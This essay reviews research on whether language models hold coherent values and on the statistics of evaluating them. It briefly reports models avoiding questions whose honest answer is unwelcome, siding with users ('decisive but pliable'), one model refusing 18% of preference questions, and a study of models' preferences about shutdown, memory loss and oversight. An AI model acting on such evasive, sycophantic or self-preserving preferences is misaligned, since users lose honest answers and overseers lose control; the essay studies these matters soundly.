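A model that prefers saving an alligator to giving someone ten minutes of happiness should still prefer it when the happiness is weaker. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this idea to test whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. The researchers took outcomes from "Utility Engineering" and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through "A human is happy for ten minutes", to happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

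The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders and kept 100 on which it reliably recovered the intended order. They tested ten models, six of them with reasoning both on and off, for 16 configurations. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from the selection, since the researchers had already removed ladders that GPT-5.5 could not reliably order.

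The models then compared each step 20 times with each of 30 fixed outcomes, such as saving one alligator. Each ladder therefore has seven choice rates per fixed outcome, which should never fall as the steps get better. On average, only 59.5% of these sets of seven met that condition. When the fixed outcome was the alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose human happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

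The preferences can be consistent despite a fall. If a language model chooses one step over the alligator 90% of the time and a better step 85% of the time, it still prefers both to the alligator. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows such falls, because a better outcome can also have noisier utility. The preferences form a cycle only if the fall crosses 50%, so that the language model prefers the worse step to the alligator and the alligator to the better step.

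Chance could also produce many falls. Ajayi and colleagues' example of a coherent curve rises through 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If a model had these rates and its 20 answers at each step were independent, its observed rates would pass the test only about 40% of the time. A model that was indifferent at every step would pass about 0.2% of the time, even though it had not contradicted itself. A score of 59.5% would therefore be compatible with perfectly ordered preferences.

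But the answers were not independent. Ajayi and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0, ten times in each order, and report that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1. So chance must explain fewer of the failures than this calculation suggests, although near ties and written reasoning leave some randomness. The paper's appendix describes two checks for sampling noise, but the headline scores do not use them. At temperature 0, a tiny change in a logit gap can also completely reverse the model's choice, so a failure does not show that the wording had a large effect.

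A model can also pass without responding to the ladder, because a curve that stays at 0% or 100% never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score (80.1%) but the smallest share of curves with a significant rising trend (58%), so some of its success may come from curves that hardly move.

GLM-4.5's base model, which has had only its initial training, passed on 10.1% of curves, while the finished model, without reasoning, passed on 79.5%. This comparison also needs care because the two models were scored differently. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* present it as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas, from which later training selects. But the researchers scored the base model by its exact probabilities, so a fall of a hundredth of a point counted as a failure. The finished model's repeated answers often produced ties, which count as passes.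 A smooth rising or falling curve fitted both models about equally well, explaining 96% of the variance in each.

A fixed mixture of coherent personas would pass the test, because if every persona becomes more likely to choose a ladder's outcome as that outcome improves, the average over personas must rise too. The failures could occur only if the wording of each step changes which personas respond, or if individual personas are incoherent.

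Overall, the ladders fit a stable ranking with errors that depend on the exact sentences. A simple regression using only a step's position and the identity of the fixed outcome scored 0.92 at predicting unseen choices, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.66 when the steps were shuffled. Style may explain some of the remaining falls. One of GLM's two falls came at the fourth step of the happiness ladder, which is the short original sentence, while the steps around it are longer and more explicit.

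Ajayi and colleagues argue against this reading because they expect errors to be spread evenly across subjects, and models passed much more often on ladders about life and species than on those about personal freedom or religion. But errors are more likely to change the choice when two options are nearly tied, so we should expect an uneven spread. The religion result also comes from only one ladder, and the personal freedom result from three.

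### More than one ranking

The hidden policy need not be a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. They used four wordings and both orders of the options. They then tested whether the choice rates satisfied a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

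$$p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},p_{BC})\quad\text{whenever } p_{AB}\text{ and }p_{BC}\text{ are at least }\tfrac12$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the probability of choosing A over B. A single ranking satisfies the condition if the same kind of noise affects every item. In nearly all cases, the models violated the condition more than such a ranking could explain, and they still did so when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. So errors caused by wording cannot be the whole explanation.

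The test does not rule out a ranking in which some items are noisier than others, as in the Thurstonian model. But Chawla and colleagues found some true cycles, which do rule out such a ranking. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

Several consistent rankings can combine to produce a cycle. Suppose a model follows each of three rankings a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind,

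$$p_{ij}=\sum_k\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

in which the language model picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, guesses with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses between items $i$ and $j$ according to their scores $\theta$ in that ranking. This often predicted choices better than a single ranking did.

On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and 2.6 for data from people. But it was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, and that model is unlikely to hold five different opinions about which American cities are larger. This suggests that extra rankings can reflect ignorance or error as well as multiple values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

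### Whether preferences predict other behaviour

A value would matter little if it appeared only when a researcher asked about it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two companies, which they do not name. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair drawn from 72 potential donation recipients. They also asked it to rank 36 of these directly, and the two methods agreed closely (correlations of 0.91–0.92).

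In separate conversations, the models were asked which of two entities a user should donate to. Their advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among the 36 entities, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80–0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice that involved entities they liked less.

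These results suggest that models have a stable ranking rather than one that each prompt creates. But asking which charity a model prefers is similar to asking which one a user should choose, so the same associations from the training text could determine both answers without the model having any goal concerning the charities. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

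Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, two showed no relationship, and one tended to do worse for them. The largest differences were under one percentage point. On longer tasks that involved web searches or computer security, they found no effect, though they tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small one. The preferences thus predicted the models' advice much better than their performance on tasks. Training to be helpful may override the preferences when a user needs a task done, or the preferences may be too shallow to affect effort.

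Models also show preferences in the tasks they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models avoided tedious work and tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern with size, and Llama 3.1 8B passed more ladder tests than GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The two experiments measured coherence differently, so both findings could be right.

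### Stated principles and choices in scenarios

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the two in language models. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models specific cases, such as a self-driving car that can swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five. On average, the rate at which a model followed a principle differed between the general question and the cases by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, out of a maximum of 1.

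Some of this gap is due to chance. If a model followed a principle half the time in both settings, and the researchers had ten independent answers from each, the two rates would still differ by about 0.18 on average. The questions also don't always match. One asks whether people in general put physical attractiveness ahead of money when choosing a partner, while the related scenario tells the model that it is Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income. Other scenarios change the facts, for example by having the swerve hit two people instead of one, which a principle about sacrificing one person doesn't cover.

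The gap between stated and revealed values also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then inferred rankings of the same values from the models' responses to 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both settings, the stated and revealed rankings of Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left out those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

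One explanation is that forced choices mixed real priorities with answers to questions on which the model had no view. Such questions seem to have been common, since between 48% and 100% of the abstract answers, depending on the model, were neutral once neutral answers were allowed. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A model may have a clear ranking in the abstract and still think that most real cases depend on the details, or it may have learned to sound balanced. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

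Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into the system prompt before the dilemmas. If the model had a stable set of values and sometimes failed to apply it, a reminder might help. The effect was inconsistent, and for the Claude models, the match between the stated ranking and the model's choices got worse. But a ranked list of 16 values may be hard to follow, so this is weak evidence against a hidden value.

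### What retraining can show

Developers can train directly for consistency. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes methods that teach a model to give the same output, or to have similar internal activations, whether or not a prompt contains distracting text. The paper applies these methods to attempts to manipulate a model, such as persona attacks, but developers could also apply them to paraphrases of a moral question.

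A developer who trained a model to say yes to every wording of a question would get consistent answers whether the model's earlier answers had deviated from a hidden value or had no value behind them. That consistency would therefore not prove that the model had a hidden value before training. Libert and colleagues go too far in saying that output training must fail if there is no hidden policy, because a model that lacks a policy could acquire one through training.

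Training can also stop a model's verdicts from depending on the order of the options while leaving them dependent on what the user wants to hear. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) concludes that training language models on moral arguments that they score themselves makes them "decisive but pliable". The paper distinguishes tests of whether a verdict stays the same when the options are swapped from tests of whether the model sides with the person telling the story.

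A more informative experiment would train two copies of a model to give consistent verdicts, one on formal wordings and the other on casual ones, without specifying the verdict. If both copies reached the same verdict, even where the model's average verdict had differed between the two sets of wordings before training, that would be good evidence of a common value. If each copy kept the majority verdict from its own training prompts, the training would have created the consistency.

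### Some values stable, others made by the prompt

On a middle reading, models have stable values on some questions and construct an answer from the prompt on others. Psychologists have long argued that people do this. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on his work and distinguishes these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, where a person has no view but answers anyway, and from answers that merely follow the wording or order of the question.

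Several results fit the middle reading. The models' preferences among charities were nearly the same across tasks, and recommendations in the medical dilemmas mostly survived paraphrase. By contrast, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between names, cities or numbers, and found that the prompt could activate or suppress each preference. There is usually no reason to prefer one number to another, so it is unsurprising that the choice depends on the prompt.

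Stability can also vary within one subject. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option at ten time horizons. At some horizons, most models gave the same answer whether the options were labeled a and b or x and y, but several model families became less stable at horizons in between.

But the first hypothesis can explain all of this without constructed values, because the same error reverses weak preferences more often than strong ones. If wording adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to every logit gap, a question with a hidden gap of 6 will get the same verdict on 99.9% of wordings, while one with a hidden gap of 0.5 will get its majority verdict on only about 60%.

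Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring logit gaps on several kinds of wording for each question. If weak questions have small but real values, their averages should agree across formal, casual and technical wordings, and the gap of 0.5 should reappear each time. If the prompt makes the value, the averages should settle in different places. The middle reading predicts agreement on some questions and lasting disagreement on others, including some on which the model answers firmly within each kind of wording. The second hypothesis predicts disagreement on most moral questions. (For models that reason before they answer, researchers would have to estimate verdict rates from repeated samples instead.)

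They should also predict which questions will get different answers under different prompts. Otherwise the middle reading could fit any result, since its defenders could call every answer that held steady a value and every other answer a construction. One possible predictor is how often a model answers "depends" when it is allowed to. If that rate identified the unstable questions in a new set, the middle reading would have passed a test it could have failed.

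A researcher could use the probe as a separate check by finding paraphrases that reverse a model's verdict and comparing the probe's scores for the two options under both wordings. If the scores hardly changed, the error would have entered after the evaluation, as the first hypothesis suggests. If the scores reversed too, the wording would have changed the evaluation itself, although an early misreading of the question could also reverse them. If the middle reading is right, the scores should reverse mainly on questions whose averages differed across kinds of wording, and hold steady on the rest.

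## How many samples and how many prompts an evaluation needs

A researcher can divide a limited budget between repeating prompts and adding new ones. The best split depends on which of the three views of a model's value she holds, because each requires different measurements.

If a model's value is defined as its most frequent answer to a prompt, an evaluator needs enough samples to see which answer leads. When the true rate of the leading answer is 90%, the majority of three samples is right 97% of the time. At 70%, the evaluator needs 15 samples to be right 95% of the time, and at 55% about 270. Most prompts may not be that close, since Larsen found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 replies on 92.5% of his requests.

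If a model's value is defined as the whole distribution of its answers, an evaluator needs to estimate how often the model gives each answer. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 samples and 5 with 400.

On the dispositional view, no number of samples from one prompt is enough. An evaluator has to define a population of contexts, measure rates on many prompts from it, and find out how the rates differ between kinds of context.

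### Dividing the calls

Suppose she draws $K$ prompts at random from a population and takes $n$ samples of each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the between-prompt variance and $\sigma_w^2$ the within-prompt variance. The observed rate on one prompt misses the population's average for two reasons. The prompt's true rate differs from the average, which contributes a variance of $\sigma_b^2$, and the $n$ samples vary by chance, which contributes $\sigma_w^2/n$. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over $K$ independent prompts divides the sum by $K$. The standard error is the square root of

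$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same result for tests with right and wrong answers. More samples per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. The table shows how precise an estimate from 1,000 calls is if the between-prompt variance is 0.05 and the within-prompt variance is 0.16. A model that says yes 70% of the time overall could have these variances.

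| Prompts | Samples of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.014 |

The second term is the same in every row because the number of calls is fixed, so all of the improvement comes from adding prompts. With a single prompt, the researcher's estimate could easily be 20 points or more from the population's average.

If the model answers with one token and the evaluator can read the token probabilities, the second term disappears and the standard error for 1,000 prompts falls to 0.007.

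New prompts are not free, however, since someone has to write each rewording and check that it keeps the meaning. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, include this cost. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and each call costs $c_g$, a fixed budget pays for a number of prompts proportional to $1/(c_p+nc_g)$. The researcher therefore wants to minimise

$$\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right)(c_p+nc_g)$$

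Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

With the variances in the table, and if a prompt costs as much as 25 calls, the best number of samples per prompt is about nine. A budget worth 1,000 calls would cover 29 prompts with nine samples each, for a standard error of 0.048, or 38 prompts with one sample each, for a standard error of 0.074.

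Repeating each prompt can reduce the variance by at most a factor of $1+\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same prompt and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems and got a median factor of 1.34, which would narrow a confidence interval by at most 14%. The factor was low partly because they used a temperature of 0.3 and the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. It can be much higher for value questions. If Himmelreich's four wordings of the lever question were the whole population of prompts, the factor would be about 1.3 for GPT-4o and about 40 for o3, so repetition would help far more with o3.

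### Why one sample per prompt is not enough

Sampling each of 1,000 prompts once gives the most precise average, but it can't show where the variation comes from. A result of 700 yeses and 300 noes would fit both Model A and Model B.

A second sample of each prompt separates them, because only Model A's two samples would disagree. The chance of a disagreement is $2p_s(1-p_s)$, so the within-prompt variance is half the average rate of disagreement. With the variances in the table, taking two samples of 500 prompts raises the standard error only from 0.014 to 0.016. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that the main reason to repeat their coding problems is to estimate the two variances, and that two or three runs are enough to do so.

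Telling individual prompts apart takes more repetition. The share of the variance in observed rates that reflects real differences between prompts, often called reliability, is

$$G=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/n}$$

In the example, reliability is 0.24 with one sample per prompt and 0.76 with ten, and reaching 0.80 takes 13 samples. People who hold the dispositional view need this kind of precision because they have to work out which features of a prompt change the answer.

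Noisy measurements also make the link between a model's preferences and its other behaviour look weaker than it is. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) study a similar problem, in which researchers use a model's answers to predict people's. They show that sampling only one answer for each simulated person biases the estimated effect towards zero, and that averaging several answers reduces the bias.

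### Random draws from a stated population

The formula assumes that the researcher draws her prompts independently from a population she can describe. If she cares only about a fixed set, such as the one template a clinic uses for every patient, the between-prompt term drops out and every row of the table has a standard error of 0.013. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks a fixed set is rarely the right target for a test, and cites a driving exam with published questions as an exception.

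A common shortcut is to treat all the replies as independent. For 100 prompts with ten samples each, this gives a standard error of 0.0145. That is too small for a claim about the population of prompts, where it should be 0.026, and slightly too large for a claim about those 100 prompts. On the coding problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the shortcut made intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

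Treating related prompts as independent can also make the standard error too small. Ten translations of each of ten dilemmas are not 100 independent prompts, because a model's answers to the translations of one dilemma will tend to agree. Miller describes a correction that tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Two models being compared should receive the same prompts. If a wording raises both models' rates of yes by ten points, the effect cancels out in the difference between them. Sampling noise doesn't cancel, so sampling each prompt repeatedly becomes more valuable. Suppose each model has the variances in the table and their rates of yes have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. With 100 shared prompts, going from one sample per prompt to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.058 to 0.023. Wang compared many pairs of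 models on standard tests and found that sampling noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. This is less clear for questions about values, because a wording that makes one model more likely to say yes may make another less likely to.

### Answers that never appear

Some answers are so rare that a researcher may never see them. If a model gives an answer with probability $r$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ independent samples is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies

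$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 samples without the answer, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the model gives it less than about 1% of the time. She needs 3,000 samples to lower this limit to 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for side effects and warns that seeing none doesn't show that a treatment never causes them.

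A limit of 1% is weak for a widely used model, since it allows up to 10,000 such answers in a million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also converts a failure rate to an expected number of failures, and cautions that the result depends on how broadly one defines a failure.

The limit applies only to the prompt the researcher sampled. In the insider-trading experiment by Libert and colleagues, three models never broke the law in 27,000 trials with reworded versions of the prompt. This puts the average rate across those models and versions below about one in 9,000. But the experiment sampled each model only 300 times per version, so the limit for any one model on any one version is still 1%.

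This distinction matters in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) finds that many prompts have a small chance of producing a harmful reply, and that much of the risk in use comes from the prompts with the highest chance. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always gets a terrible answer and the others never do. Sampling one randomly chosen prompt 300 times has a 0.1% chance of finding the problem, while sampling 300 different prompts once each has a 26% chance. If a million users each sent one random prompt, about 1,000 of them would get the terrible answer. Researchers are also developing ways to estimate the probability of rare answers without waiting for them to appear. One of the methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits the path to a rare output into stages and multiplies their probabilities.

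### Designs from other subjects

Several studies have divided up the variance in models' answers on subjects other than values. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had twelve models list uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples of each. The breakdown of variance was very different for the originality of the ideas than for their number.

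| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated samples | 11% | 34% |

For a single model, the variance between prompts includes variance from the interaction between model and prompt. The variance between repeated samples is therefore about a fifth of the variance between prompts for originality, but more than twice as large as it for the number of ideas. If a new prompt cost as much as 25 calls, the best design would take two samples per prompt to measure originality and seven or eight to measure the number of ideas, even though both scores come from the same replies.

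The 36% share for prompts also depends on which prompts the researchers included. Rewording the basic prompt, reordering it or adding typos made little difference to originality. The large effects came from prompts that asked for more originality, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. With only the minor changes, the share would probably have been much smaller.

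*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) concerns companies' reputations, but its larger design could be adapted to values. It combined 20 brands, eight languages, three AI providers and 15 prompts, for 12,933 replies. Software scored each reply as negative, neutral or positive. A statistical model estimated that language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores, brand for 1.5% and prompt for 1.1%.

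When Żatuchin removed English, the share attributed to language fell to 5.1%. Removing any other language left it between 26.8% and 28.0%. English replies made up an eighth of the total but received 88% of the negative scores. We can't tell from the study whether those replies were really more negative or the software scored English differently.

An earlier version of the paper advised researchers how to divide their calls between repeats, prompts, providers and languages. Żatuchin withdrew that advice, partly because the three prompts he had repeated were different tasks, such as describing a brand and recommending it, rather than paraphrases. The remaining 69% of the variance also mixes sampling noise with the effects of every combination of factors. A similar study of values would need paraphrased prompts and at least two samples of every combination.

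His other study, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), shows why no fixed number of runs suits every evaluation. It measures how many brands a model names. For 250 different questions, a single run had a reliability of 0.84. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, reliability was 0.27 after five runs. Reaching 0.80 would take an estimated 56 runs, and the uncertainty range for that estimate has no upper limit. Żatuchin recommends estimating the two variances in a pilot study and then using $4\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ runs, the number at which $G$ equals 0.80.

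But low reliability isn't always a problem. If the prompts are paraphrases of one moral question, low reliability can mean that their true rates hardly differ, as they should for a consistent model. The rule is useful for telling prompts apart, so a researcher who wants only their average can ignore it.

### Different ways of asking

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this method to preferences. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as being shut down or losing its memory between conversations. He used five question formats, including forced choices and direct requests for an exchange rate, and ran each five times. Only five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three left out, refused 18% of the questions, and all of its exchange-rate answers that could be scored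 were exactly zero.

Hung wanted to know how reliably the formats recover what is distinctive about each model's ranking of the outcomes. With $I$ formats and $n$ runs of each, his estimate is

$$G=\frac{0.028}{0.028+0.196/I+0.328/(In)}$$

Here 0.028 is the variance in a model's preferences that stays stable across formats, 0.196 is the variance that changes with the format, and 0.328 is the variance between repeated runs. Five formats with five runs each give a reliability of 0.35. Doubling the runs per format raises it to 0.38, and doubling the formats instead raises it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 with five runs per format would take about 38 formats.

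The figure of 38 assumes that the five formats were drawn at random from a population of formats, which they were not. Forced choices gave almost the same ranking as asking models to predict their own choices (a correlation of 0.99), and two formats that traded points against a rising cost also agreed well with each other (0.86). But forced choices had a correlation of about zero with one of those cost formats and −0.29 with the other, though Hung can't fully rule out a scoring error as the cause of the negative correlation. Averaging more formats would give a steadier number, but it might combine answers to different questions. Reliability also varied by outcome, from 0 for deletion of the model's weights to 0.89 for human oversight.

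### Who chooses the prompts

A standard error doesn't account for the choice of which population of prompts to sample. Suppose a model approves of a lie in 20% of school essays and 80% of forum posts. If essays make up 90% of the population, the average is 26%. If forum posts make up 90%, it is 74%. With 1,000 random prompts, the standard error would be about 1.4 points in either case, yet two careful researchers who chose different populations could report opposite majority answers for the same model.

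The purpose of an evaluation can narrow the choice of prompts. A company that wants to know how much bad advice its users receive can draw prompts from its own records. Outside researchers rarely have those records, and the mix of prompts changes when the product attracts new users. To find out whether a model can be talked into approving of fraud, a tester should look for the prompts that produce the worst answers instead of averaging across prompts. Someone who wants to know what the model values in general has no natural way to weight the prompts.

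The population of paraphrases depends on the procedure used to write them, and that procedure can affect results as much as any other factor. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two models rewrite 1,000 complaints in the voices of 36 personas, then measured how likely a decision system was to award money. For a given complaint, the choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variance in that probability. The personas, which the experiment was designed to test, accounted for less than 2%, not counting any effects that differed between the two models. A researcher who used only one model to write paraphrases would miss the variation between models.

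She can limit these problems by describing the population before she collects any answers and by reporting a rate for each kind of context as well as the average. Anyone who prefers other weights can then recalculate the average, although they can't include a context that she left out. The separate rates are less precise than the average because each rests on fewer prompts. If she divides 1,000 prompts equally among four contexts and samples each prompt once, the standard error is about 0.03 for each context and 0.04 for the difference between two of them, so she could detect a gap of ten points but probably not one of five.
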